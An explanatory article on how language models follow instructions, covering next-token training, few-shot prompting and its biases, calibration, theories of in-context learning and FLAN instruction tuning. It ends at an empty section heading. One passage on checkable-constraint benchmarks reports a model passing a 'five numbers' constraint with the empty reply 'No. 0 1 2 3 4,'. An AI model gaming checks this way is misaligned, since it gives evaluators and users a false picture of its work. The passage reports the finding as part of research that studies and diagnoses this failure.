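# Instruction tuning and few-shot prompting for making language models follow instructions

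## What a language model does with an instruction

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people use them by typing instructions such as "summarise this report" or "translate this sentence". However, a model trained only to continue text follows instructions unreliably. Few-shot prompting can improve this by changing the text that goes into the model, and instruction tuning can do so by changing the model itself.

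### Predicting the next token

Language models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens are whole words. Words in other languages break into more tokens. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers.

Given the phrase "So long and thanks for", a model might assign the next token a probability of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To generate text, the software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the phrase and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the most probable next token is "the", at 0.77. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end. The user's starting text is called the prompt.

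The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion of them. Training sets these numbers. Developers feed the network a very large amount of text, mostly from the web, and at every position they look up the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. The penalty for a passage, called the loss, is

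L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_t is token number t of the passage, y_<t is the tokens before it, and x is any text that precedes the passage (there may be none). The sum runs over every t. With natural logarithms, if the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08, the loss for that token is 0.82 if the true next word was "all" and 2.53 if it was "that". A probability of 1 for the true word gives a loss of 0. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. During training, the network always receives the true preceding tokens, even where its own guess was different.

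The loss uses logarithms because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. After the example phrase, the tokens "all the" have a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Their loss is 0.82 + 0.26 = 1.08, which is −log 0.34. The weights with the smallest loss are therefore the ones that make the training text most probable, and statisticians call this fitting by maximum likelihood. In practice, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, developers divide the sum by the number of tokens.

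A model with only this training is a base model. The formula has no term for a user, a request or a right answer.

### When the likely continuation is another request

A base model can still answer some questions, because answers often follow questions in its training text, as in the many question-and-answer lists on the web. After "Q: Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:" the token "Charles" is very probable, and "Darwin" is very probable after it.

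A request on its own has no such predictable continuation. The best-known example is in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), where the prompt was "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and three more requests of the same form, about relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a reasonable prediction, because a document where such a sentence stands alone could well be a list of homework exercises, and the next line would then be another exercise.

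Further samples in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) fit that reading. When given a definition of "serendipity" and asked for a sentence using the word, GPT-3 wrote three more vocabulary exercises. When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote three other story assignments. When asked to turn a recipe into a shopping list, it wrote the next step of the recipe, with an oven temperature. When asked what a certain list did in a piece of code, it wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped.

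The samples are not necessarily typical, because Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts to illustrate a point, although they did not choose among the outputs. In other runs, GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time. It also answered three numbered questions about a news article in the right format, with one clear mistake. They add that it can write stories in French or explain code if the user words the prompt more carefully. Its failures therefore come largely from which continuations it treats as probable, and only partly from limits on what it can produce.

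Ouyang and colleagues call the next-token objective "misaligned" because predicting a webpage is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, made the same point in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), calling predicting the next word "very different" from doing a task the user wants.

### Changing the prompt or changing the weights

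The easier remedy is to leave the model's weights unchanged and write a better prompt. In the zero-shot setting, the prompt holds only an instruction, such as "Translate English to French", and the input. In the few-shot setting, it also holds several worked examples, such as English words with their French equivalents, before the word to translate. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could process at once, and on many tests they got better results than with an instruction alone.

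Researchers call this adaptation in-context learning. The name can mislead, because the model's weights don't change and the effect is gone when the next conversation starts with an empty prompt. The word "demonstration" is also ambiguous. Many papers use it for worked examples in a prompt, but it also means an answer that someone writes as a training target. The second sense is more useful to keep.

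Fine-tuning changes a trained model's weights by training it further on new data. When GPT-3 appeared, developers usually fine-tuned a model for one task at a time, on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. Supervised fine-tuning on instructions uses the loss from the formula above, where x is now the instruction and y is the target answer. Only the answer's tokens count towards the loss. This therefore raises the probability of a good answer given the request, which training on web text does only by accident. Post-training is the general name for any changes developers make to the weights after the base model is finished.

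### What the user wrote and what the user meant

Even a person can find an instruction hard to follow without examples. Brown and colleagues cite a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, which doesn't specify the table's format or contents. Worked examples would make both clear.

Ouyang and colleagues use the term explicit intentions for what a user states in the text. A typical example is the constraint "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less." Implicit intentions are left unwritten, such as that the answer should be true, insult no one, and stay on the task. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, spoke to Axios about following intentions "stated and unstated".

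Following an instruction can conflict with being truthful or harmless. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT, the model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, why it is important to eat socks after meditating. InstructGPT answered the question as asked and offered several theories, which made the reply a poor one, because a user who asks sincerely needs to hear that the premise is false. The conflict is sharper when a request is harmful. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user when they trained the model, but in their final evaluations they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A model could therefore do what its training rewarded and still lose marks in the evaluation, so any score for "instruction following" depends on which of these qualities the raters were told to count.

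### Four kinds of measurement

One way to test a model is to give it tasks with known answers and count how many it gets right. For instruction following, these must be held-out tasks, meaning tasks kept out of training, because the aim is a model that can handle instructions it has not met before. Leaving out single datasets is not enough, because others may be very similar. Super-NaturalInstructions, a large training collection, contains 25 datasets on textual entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), so a model trained on 24 of them has already practiced most of what the last one tests. The usual solution is to withhold whole clusters of similar tasks, as O'Connor (2025) describes in *Instructions and Alignment*, a set of university lecture slides. Accuracy still can't be used to score requests without a single right answer, which are common. According to Ouyang and colleagues,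 classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers used its models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

For open-ended requests, researchers can show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which the judges prefer its answer. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for such work, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The contractors judged answers to prompts written by OpenAI's customers without seeing what the customers needed the answers for, so a win rate may not show whether a model did what the user meant.

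Human judges are slow and expensive, so it has become common to use another language model instead, which scores one answer or picks the better of two. Jurafsky and Martin recommend comparing its judgments with those of human experts on a small sample. Without that check, a high score may reflect the judging model's preferences, despite faults that a person would notice. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* that results from both human and model judges can change with the choice of evaluator. In part of their work, they average the scores of three judging models.

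A short program can test whether a response meets some requirements, such as a word limit or a required keyword, so these checkable constraints need no judge. *LIFT* (2026), a paper about a newer test of this kind, credits IFEval (2023) as the first benchmark for measuring instruction following. IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three checkable constraints. One prompt asks for an essay of more than 30 sentences on aluminium cans in food storage that includes the words "waste", "material" and "meal".

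The program counts the sentences and finds the words, but it does not check whether the essay is good or even about cans. Yoon and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Pro, a recent Chinese model, for an explanation and required the reply to contain exactly five numbers. The whole reply was "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and it passed. The judging models gave it 2.00 out of 10 for how well it answered the request, compared with 9.33 for the model's reply without the constraint. Yoon and colleagues point out that Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation site, rates instruction following by constraint scores alone. Such tests also cover a narrow range of instructions. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) acknowledges that many constraints in real requests are not easy to check automatically, and that the ones a program can check may look contrived.

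### Three methods, 2020 to 2022

Three methods for making models follow instructions appeared within about two years. In 2020 Brown and colleagues showed that GPT-3 could perform a task from worked examples in the prompt, with no further training. In 2021 two projects, FLAN and T0, fine-tuned models on large collections of existing datasets rewritten as instructions with answers. In January 2022 OpenAI announced InstructGPT, which it trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people rank several answers to a prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

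The development of these methods overlapped more than their publication dates suggest. Researchers had used RLHF since 2017, at first to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. OpenAI deployed an early version of InstructGPT, fine-tuned only on human-written answers, in January 2021, months before the FLAN paper came out.

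## Few-shot prompting: how worked examples in the prompt set a task

### From the prompt to a label

A few-shot prompt gets a base model to answer by making the answer the most probable continuation of the text. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gives a three-line prompt for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The first line is "Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative" and the second is "Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive". The third line, "Input: Amazing. Sentiment:", contains the new review and stops where the label should come.

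The model processes the three lines as one passage. Suppose it gives "Positive" a probability of 0.45 as the next token and "Negative" 0.15, with the other 0.40 spread over thousands of other tokens. The software uses only the two labels' probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 0.75 and 0.25, so the prediction is "Positive". The prompt contains no description of the task, but after two lines of this form a third is very likely, which makes a sentiment label much more probable than it would be after the word "Amazing" alone.

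Longer answers need a correction, because each additional token tends to lower a phrase's probability. If one option is a single token with a probability of 0.3, and another has two tokens with 0.5 each, the second option scores only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Brown and colleagues therefore compared the options by probability per token on most of their multiple-choice tests, which would favor the second option here. On three datasets, they got better results by dividing each option's probability after the question by its probability after the bare word "Answer:". This removes the advantage of phrases that are common regardless of the question. Tasks with free-form answers, such as translation, have no options to compare, so the model writes out the answer.

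### What GPT-3 could do with examples

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with no examples, one example, and as many examples as it could process at once. For each test question, they drew the examples at random, usually from the task's training data. The table gives GPT-3's accuracy on some of the tests.

| Test | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
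| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| ARC Challenge (school science questions) | 51.4% | 53.2% | 51.5% |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The TriviaQA result got a lot of attention because GPT-3 had to answer from its weights alone. T5-11B, an earlier model fine-tuned for such questions, scored 50.1%, or 60.5% with extra training. A fine-tuned system that could also search 21 million documents scored 68.0%.

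Examples helped more on some tests than on others. GPT-3 gained 7 points on TriviaQA and 27 on WebQuestions, and Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unusual for the model. On LAMBADA, the right answer is always a single word that ends the sentence, but nothing in the passage indicates this, so a model also assigns probability to longer continuations. Brown and colleagues rewrote the test as fill-in-the-blank exercises. Several examples in this format made the requirement clear, but a single example lowered the score. On the science questions, examples made almost no difference.

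Larger models gained more from examples. Brown and colleagues trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion weights, and averaged their scores over 42 tests. Accuracy rose steadily with size even without examples, but it rose faster when the prompt included them. On LAMBADA, the fill-in-the-blank format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised the largest model's by 10.

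GPT-3 also did badly on several tasks. ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using questions chosen because they are hard for language models. Every model smaller than the full GPT-3 scored about 33%, the same as guessing, and in the test's third round the full GPT-3 closed a little under half the gap between guessing and the best system. On RACE, which consists of school English exams, it was 45 points behind the best system. On QuAC, a set of conversations about a text, it did worse than a much older baseline. It scored 49.4% on a two-way test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and rewording the prompt did not help. Brown and colleagues noticed that many of the weak results came from tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text.

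GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a group of eight language tests, when given 32 examples per task, while the best fine-tuned systems averaged 89.0. Few-shot prompting made one model usable for many tasks, but developers who needed the highest accuracy on a single task still had good reason to fine-tune.

### The same examples in a different order

The results behind these averages depended heavily on details of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights on SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences with two labels. They put four examples in each prompt and tried every order. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time. They also wrote 14 other formats, including question-and-answer layouts and text that resembled a web page. Some formats did better on average, but accuracy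 varied widely with the choice of examples in all of them.

Adding more examples did not reliably help. The variation stayed high with 16 examples, and on DBPedia, a test with 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. Zhao and colleagues found that the model often just repeated that example's label.

They traced the instability to three biases. The first is towards labels that are frequent in the prompt. In a test of factual recall with four examples, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the example answers, when only 24.7% should have. The second is towards whatever comes last in the prompt. With three positive examples followed by one negative, the model labelled nearly 90% of the reviews negative. The third is towards words that are common in the training text. On DBPedia, the model predicted the topic "book" 11 times as often as "artist",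 although the test has equal numbers of each.

All three biases mostly shift the probabilities in one direction. For one sentiment prompt, the model gave "Positive" such high probabilities that it mislabelled many negative reviews. It still ranked the reviews well, so requiring a probability of 0.68 for "Positive" instead of 0.5 would have given 94% accuracy.

### Calibration

Finding the right threshold normally takes labelled data, and a user with only four examples has none to spare. Zhao and colleagues propose measuring the bias with an input that has no content. They keep the prompt the same and put "N/A" in place of the review. An unbiased model would give each label a probability of 0.5, but with the two-example prompt above, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 0.618.

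The correction divides each label's probability for the real input by its probability for the empty one:

q(label) ∝ p(label | prompt, input) / p(label | prompt, "N/A")

Suppose the model gives "Positive" 0.7 and "Negative" 0.3 for "N/A", and 0.6 and 0.4 for a real review. Without calibration, the prediction is "Positive". Calibration divides each probability for the review by the corresponding one for "N/A", which gives 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives about 0.39 and 0.61, so the prediction changes to "Negative". This makes sense because the review made "Positive" less probable than it was with no review. With two labels, the method amounts to moving the threshold for "Positive" from 0.5 to the probability the model gives it for "N/A", here 0.7.

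Zhao and colleagues average the probabilities over three empty inputs: "N/A", a mask symbol and no text. The procedure raised the average accuracy of GPT-3 and its predecessor GPT-2 by up to 30 points and made results vary less between prompts. Brown and colleagues had done a similar division with "Answer:", but Zhao and colleagues put the empty input after the worked examples, so it also measures the bias the examples introduce.

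Calibration did not eliminate the effect of example order. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested all 24 orders of four examples on models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy on SST-2, while others gave about 50%. Calibration raised accuracy a lot, but accuracy still varied widely with order. Larger models helped on only some tasks. The full GPT-3 averaged 93.9% on SST-2, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but it averaged 71.2% when classifying sentences as subjective or objective, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

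No order of the examples worked well for every model. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the second largest. Across all 24 orders, the scores of the 2.7-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

Lu and colleagues noticed that bad orders usually made a model give the same label to almost everything, and they used this to find better orders without labelled data. They had the model continue each of the 24 prompts to generate new inputs, and pooled these without their labels. They then ran every order on the pool and calculated the entropy of the predicted labels, −Σ p log p, where p is each label's share of the predictions. An even split between two labels has an entropy of 0.69, and a 90/10 split has 0.33. Choosing orders with high entropy raised accuracy by an average of 13% in relative terms across 11 tasks.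 The method assumes that the true labels are fairly balanced, so it would work poorly for tasks like fraud detection, where one answer is rare.

Calibration did less well in later work. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, ran ten models on 279 tasks, each in base and instruction-tuned versions. One of their measures of bias is the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the different labels, divided by its overall accuracy. A model that gets 90% of "yes" cases and 30% of "no" cases right, with equal numbers of each, scores 0.5. With two examples or none, all the Llama-2 models, an open family from Meta, scored 0.6 or more. With eight examples the scores fell to around 0.4, and adding more made little difference. The method of Zhao and colleagues gave little or no gain in accuracy in these tests, and it made the bias of instruction-tuned models substantially worse. An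 alternative method that estimates the bias from the model's predictions on the worked examples did better.

The order of examples still matters in newer models, but much less. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, from small open ones to GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5, using ten sets of examples in ten orders each. Changing only the order gave an average standard deviation of 1.97 points, and changing only the examples gave 2.25. In the experiments of Lu and colleagues, the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 had a standard deviation of 10.7 points on SST-2, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks and numbers of examples. GPT-5-nano was slightly more sensitive to order than the average, at 2.3 points. Li and colleagues did not test any of the leading commercial models.

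They also searched for good orders of the examples by trying up to 128 on labelled data. For classification, this reached 99% of the best order's accuracy. But choosing reliably took about 250 labelled cases, and someone with that many may well prefer to fine-tune. An order that was good for one set of mathematics problems was also no better than a random one for another set.

### Random labels and reversed labels

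Wrong labels in the examples often do little harm, even though the order of the examples can matter a lot. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct label of every worked example with a random one. They tested six models of up to 175 billion weights on 26 datasets, with 16 examples per prompt. Accuracy generally fell by only 0 to 5 points. In some cases, examples with entirely wrong labels kept more than 90% of the improvement that correctly labelled examples gave over no examples. The largest drop was nearly 10 points on classification, for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, but it still did better than with no examples.

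Min and colleagues then changed other parts of the prompt to find out how the examples helped. When they replaced the example inputs with random sentences from an unrelated source, most models lost 3 to 16 points. When they replaced the label names with random English words, models that predicted labels in the usual way lost 5 to 16 points. Removing the labels entirely lowered performance further. In these tests, the examples helped mostly by showing what kind of text to expect, which labels exist and the format that pairs them.

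This evidence has a weakness: on many of the classification datasets, three of the models did no better than guessing when they predicted labels in the usual way, even with correct examples, so random labels couldn't lower their scores much. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and give those results less weight, and the effect also appears in the models that did well.

Random labels contain no rule that a model could follow, so Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed the labels instead. In their prompts, every positive review was labeled "negative" and every negative review "positive". They scored the answers against the correct labels, so a model that ignored the labels in the prompt would keep its normal accuracy, while one that followed them would score far below 50%.

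OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% when the examples had correct labels and 22.5% when the labels were reversed. It would have scored 9.7% if it had followed the reversal perfectly. The original GPT-3 models only fell to about 50%, while PaLM, a family of base models from Google, fell as low as 31%. Wei and colleagues conclude that only large or capable enough models can follow examples that contradict the ordinary meaning of the words.

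The result was similar with labels that mean nothing. When "foo" and "bar" replace "negative" and "positive", a model must work out from the examples what each label stands for. Small models lost a lot of accuracy, while large ones lost very little. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored at chance with 8 and 62 billion weights and well above it with 540 billion.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. The largest model that Min and colleagues tested was the original GPT-3, which Wei and colleagues group with the small models because it never followed reversed labels. Min and colleagues' findings are therefore good evidence about the models of 2020 to 2022, but they don't show that examples in general teach only the format. Small models still don't reliably follow reversed labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that, on two sets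 of film reviews, small models gave the reversed label only 51.6% and 52.6% of the time, which is about what random guessing between two labels would produce.

Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM instruction-tuned on a large collection of tasks, did better than PaLM with meaningless labels, and its smallest version gained 9.6 points. But with reversed labels, PaLM fell below chance and no Flan-PaLM model did. Tuning on tasks with ordinary label names apparently makes a model rely more on what those names mean. This can't be a general effect of training models to follow instructions, because text-davinci-002 had such training too. However, Wei and colleagues could not isolate the effect of that training in text-davinci-002, because OpenAI had not published enough about how its models differed. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on tasks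 whose labels are arbitrary symbols restored the ability to follow reversed labels, even though the training data contained none.

### Recognising a task, or copying a pattern

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one that occurred in its training text. The best-developed theory takes the second view. On this account, the training text is a mixture of many tasks, and the examples are evidence about which of them produced the prompt. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, trace the idea to a 2022 paper by Xie and colleagues. In its basic form it is Bayes' rule:

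p(task | examples) ∝ p(task) × p(example 1 | task) × … × p(example N | task)

The examples in a prompt can fit more than one task. Tong and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the USA. Both "name the capital" and "name the largest city" fit these examples. If the prompt instead pairs Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul, only the second rule fits.

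To see how fast this works, suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.9 for the capital rule and 0.1 for the largest-city rule. An answer like Sydney has a probability of 0.02 under the capital rule, to allow for mistakes, and close to 1 under the largest-city rule. After the Australian example, the products are 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 for the capital rule and about 0.1 for the largest-city rule, so the largest-city rule now has a probability of about 0.85. After the Turkish example, its probability is more than 0.99. Examples like those for Japan and France would have left it at 0.1, however many there were.

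Tong and colleagues prove a general version of this. Once the number of examples N is large enough, the gap between the model's predictions and those of the correct task is at most βe^(−αN) + ε. The rate α depends on how well each example separates the correct task from its closest competitor. β covers factors that don't depend on N, such as how common the task was in training, and ε is how far the real model is from an ideal Bayesian one. The proof requires that the task was already part of the mixture, because a task with a prior probability of zero stays at zero however many examples there are.

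They also tested the prediction that informative examples matter more than merely correct ones. The task was to name a sport for a given country. Some prompts used distinctive national sports, which point to one rule, and others used sports that fit several rules. With eight examples, Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese open model, scored 60.2% with the distinctive sports and 20.2% with the ambiguous ones. A smaller Qwen model showed nearly the same gap.

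This account explains the findings of Min and colleagues well. Film reviews followed by "positive" and "negative" already identify the task, so a model can classify the next review from what it learned in training, even if the labels are random. In the prompts about countries, the answers matter a great deal because only they show which rule applies. The account fits less well with tasks that are unlikely to have been in the training text. Without examples, GPT-3 could hardly remove inserted symbols from words, but with 100 examples it succeeded two times out of three. Brown and colleagues take this as a sign that it learned the task from the prompt, though they could not rule out that similar text occurred in training. The success of large models with "foo" and "bar" suggests the same. One can defend the account by saying that the model had learned a more general task, such as "apply whatever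 labels the examples use", but then recognising a task is not very different from learning one.

Other research looks for the parts of the network that let a model use the examples. Language models contain many attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some of these, called induction heads, find earlier occurrences of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed. The film-review prompt ends with "Sentiment:", which appeared twice before, followed first by "Negative" and then by "Positive". An induction head would make both of those words more probable.

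In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, when models also become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When the researchers switched the heads off in small models, much of this ability disappeared. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the two changes happen together. Their measure of in-context learning was also broader than few-shot prompting, since it measured how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near the start.

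Copying would explain why the set of labels and the layout matter so much. It also fits the biases that Zhao and colleagues found, since a model that copies will tend to repeat labels from the prompt. But copying based on identical tokens does not explain how a model chooses the right label, which would require the heads to match reviews with similar meanings. Olsson and colleagues did find heads in larger models that match text more loosely, including across languages. The copying and Bayesian accounts can both be true, because the Bayesian account describes which answer the model should reach, and copying is a mechanism that could help produce it.

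### How much examples help current models

Developers now train their models to follow instructions, so a prompt no longer needs examples just to make clear that it is a request. How much examples still help with classification depends on the model. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) compares prompts with no examples to prompts with four. For GPT-5.2, a large OpenAI model, most gains were between 1% and 3%. When the model reasoned step by step, its score for sorting news articles by topic rose from 86.69 to 88.06, and its score on the sentiment test SST-2 rose from 95.31 to 96.22. It gained more where the labels are a matter of judgement, including 3.89% on detecting sarcasm. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, often gained more than 10%, but it lost 4.27% on one test of sorting questions by type.

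Worked examples can lower a model's accuracy in mathematics. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The examples included written-out solutions, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Researchers introduced it because earlier models tended to give an answer straight away. Mathstral, a model specialised for mathematics, solved 83.8% of the problems with no examples and at most 74.2% with examples from the dataset. Qwen2.5-7B solved 88.6% without examples and at most 87.6% with them.

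Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, improved with examples instead, from 67.3% to as much as 80.3%. But adding only the phrase "Let's think step by step" raised its score to 81.4%. The examples apparently helped by getting the model to reason before it answered, which the phrase did just as well.

Pushkin and colleagues also tried examples whose solutions each model had written itself. Mathstral scored up to 83.6% with solutions it had written from the bare problems, almost the same as with no examples. With solutions it had written after the phrase "Let's think step by step", it scored 85.5%, compared with 86.1% for the phrase without examples. The loss of about ten points therefore came from the style of the dataset's solutions, not from having examples in the prompt. They suggest that imitating an unfamiliar style distracts a model from the problem. Published scores may therefore understate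 what new models can do, because developers often test them with examples from the dataset.

Another of their results shows that the examples taught Qwen2.5-7B the answer format but did not make it any better at mathematics. Solutions in GSM8K end with a special marker followed by the final number. After one example, the model gave a correct answer in that format 3.0% of the time. When the researchers asked it to state its final number instead, it was right 86.9% of the time. With 16 examples, the first figure rose to 81.1% and the second fell slightly, to 84.5%. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) comes to the same conclusion for strong models. Even with eight examples selected to suit each problem, accuracy was usually the same as with none, or lower.

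GPT-3's 2,048 tokens held 10 to 100 examples, but some recent models accept a million tokens, enough for thousands. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal, Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used hundreds or thousands of examples and found large gains over few-shot prompts on many tasks. With that many examples, a model could also override associations from its training, such as when the labels were reversed. More examples do not always help, however. Min and colleagues saw little improvement beyond eight examples in older models, and Qwen2.5-7B became slightly worse at GSM8K as the number of examples from the dataset grew from 4 to 16.

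Developers' guides mostly agree with these measurements. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* covers models that work through a problem internally before answering, such as o3. It recommends trying a prompt without examples first and adding a few if the output has more complex requirements. It also warns that examples that don't quite match the instructions can make results worse. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, written for the newer GPT-5.5, still recommends examples for steering a model towards a new task. Its sample prompt labels three product reviews "Positive", "Neutral" and "Negative", much like the film reviews of 2021, but it also explains the task and tells the model to answer with a single word.

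Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure. It advises varying them so that the model doesn't pick up unintended patterns. The guides differ on how many to use. One version of Anthropic's advice recommends three to five, while Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* suggests starting with one and adding more only if the output is still wrong. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* recommends experimenting with the number, because too few may have no effect and too many can make the model follow them too closely. It also says that examples should always come with clear instructions.

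## FLAN: fine-tuning on many tasks written as instructions

Few-shot prompting requires the user to supply worked examples with every request, and GPT-3 did much worse on many tests without them. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google tried to close this gap by fine-tuning a base model on dozens of existing datasets, each rewritten as instructions with answers. They called the method instruction tuning and the resulting model FLAN, for Finetuned Language Net.

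Wei and colleagues used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but they trained the model on many tasks rather than one, hoping to improve its results on tasks outside the training set. Bosma and Wei (2021) acknowledge in *Introducing FLAN* that FLAN was not the first model trained on instructions, but they believe it was the first trained this way at scale. An earlier project that year had used a model with 140 million weights, about a thousandth of FLAN's size.

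### From a dataset entry to a training target

Writing a large set of instructions and answers from scratch would have been expensive, so Wei and colleagues took 62 public datasets and sorted them into 12 clusters by type of task. The largest clusters are summarisation (11 datasets), translation (8) and textual entailment (7). Others cover sentiment, paraphrase, reading comprehension and "closed-book" questions, which a model must answer from memory.

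FLAN uses ten handwritten templates for each dataset. Most describe the original task, but up to three reverse it. For example, with a dataset for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, a reversed template asks the model to write a negative review.

In one entailment entry, for example, the premise reports that the Russian cosmonaut Valery Polyakov spent a record 438 days in space, and the hypothesis is "Russians hold the record for the longest stay in space." The dataset's label for this pair, "entailment", becomes the target word "yes". One template gives the premise, then "Based on the paragraph above, can we conclude that", then the hypothesis and a question mark. Another puts the instruction first and marks the two sentences as "Premise" and "Hypothesis". The software picks one of the dataset's templates at random for each entry.

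Training then raises the probability of that target. As in other supervised fine-tuning, only the target's tokens count towards the loss. If the model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.2 after the question, the loss for that token is 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. With a reversed template, the target is a whole review, and the loss is summed over all its tokens.

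For classification tasks, the prompt also has the word "OPTIONS" after the question, followed by a list of the allowed answers, here "yes" and "no". Comparing only the probabilities of the allowed answers, as Brown and colleagues did, can select the wrong answer when there are many ways to say the same thing. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30, "certainly" 0.20, "it does" 0.15 and "no" 0.35. The three ways of agreeing add up to 0.65, but "no" is selected because it is more probable than "yes" alone. Listing the options shows the model which wording to use.

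### Mixing the datasets

The datasets differ enormously in size. Some of the translation sets have more than ten million entries, while CommitmentBank, an entailment set, has 250. Wei and colleagues kept at most 30,000 entries from each. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, estimates that this makes about a million pairs of instruction and answer. To decide how often to draw from each dataset, they used a rule from *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced Google's T5 model:

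w_i = min(n_i, 3,000) / Σ min(n_j, 3,000)

Here n_i is the number of entries in dataset i, and w_i is the probability that the next training entry comes from it. The sum runs over all the datasets in the mixture.

If three datasets have 30,000, 3,000 and 600 entries, the rule counts them as 3,000, 3,000 and 600. These add up to 6,600, so the sampling probabilities are about 45%, 45% and 9%. Without the limit, they would be 89%, 9% and 2%, and the model would train mostly on the largest dataset.

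Below the limit, a dataset's share still depends on its size. An entry in the set of 600 is as likely to come up as one in the set of 3,000, and ten times as likely as one in the set of 30,000. The rule also does not adjust for clusters, so summarisation, with 11 datasets, gets a larger share of the training than a cluster with three or four datasets of similar size.

FLAN's base model was LaMDA-PT, which has 137 billion weights. Google had trained it on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, computer code, dialogue and Wikipedia, about 90% of it in English. The fine-tuning took 30,000 steps, each adjusting the weights once on a batch of 8,192 tokens. The batches totaled about 246 million tokens, or about one ten-thousandth of the original training text. According to the 2022 version of the paper, a run took about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips.

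### Why each cluster needs its own model

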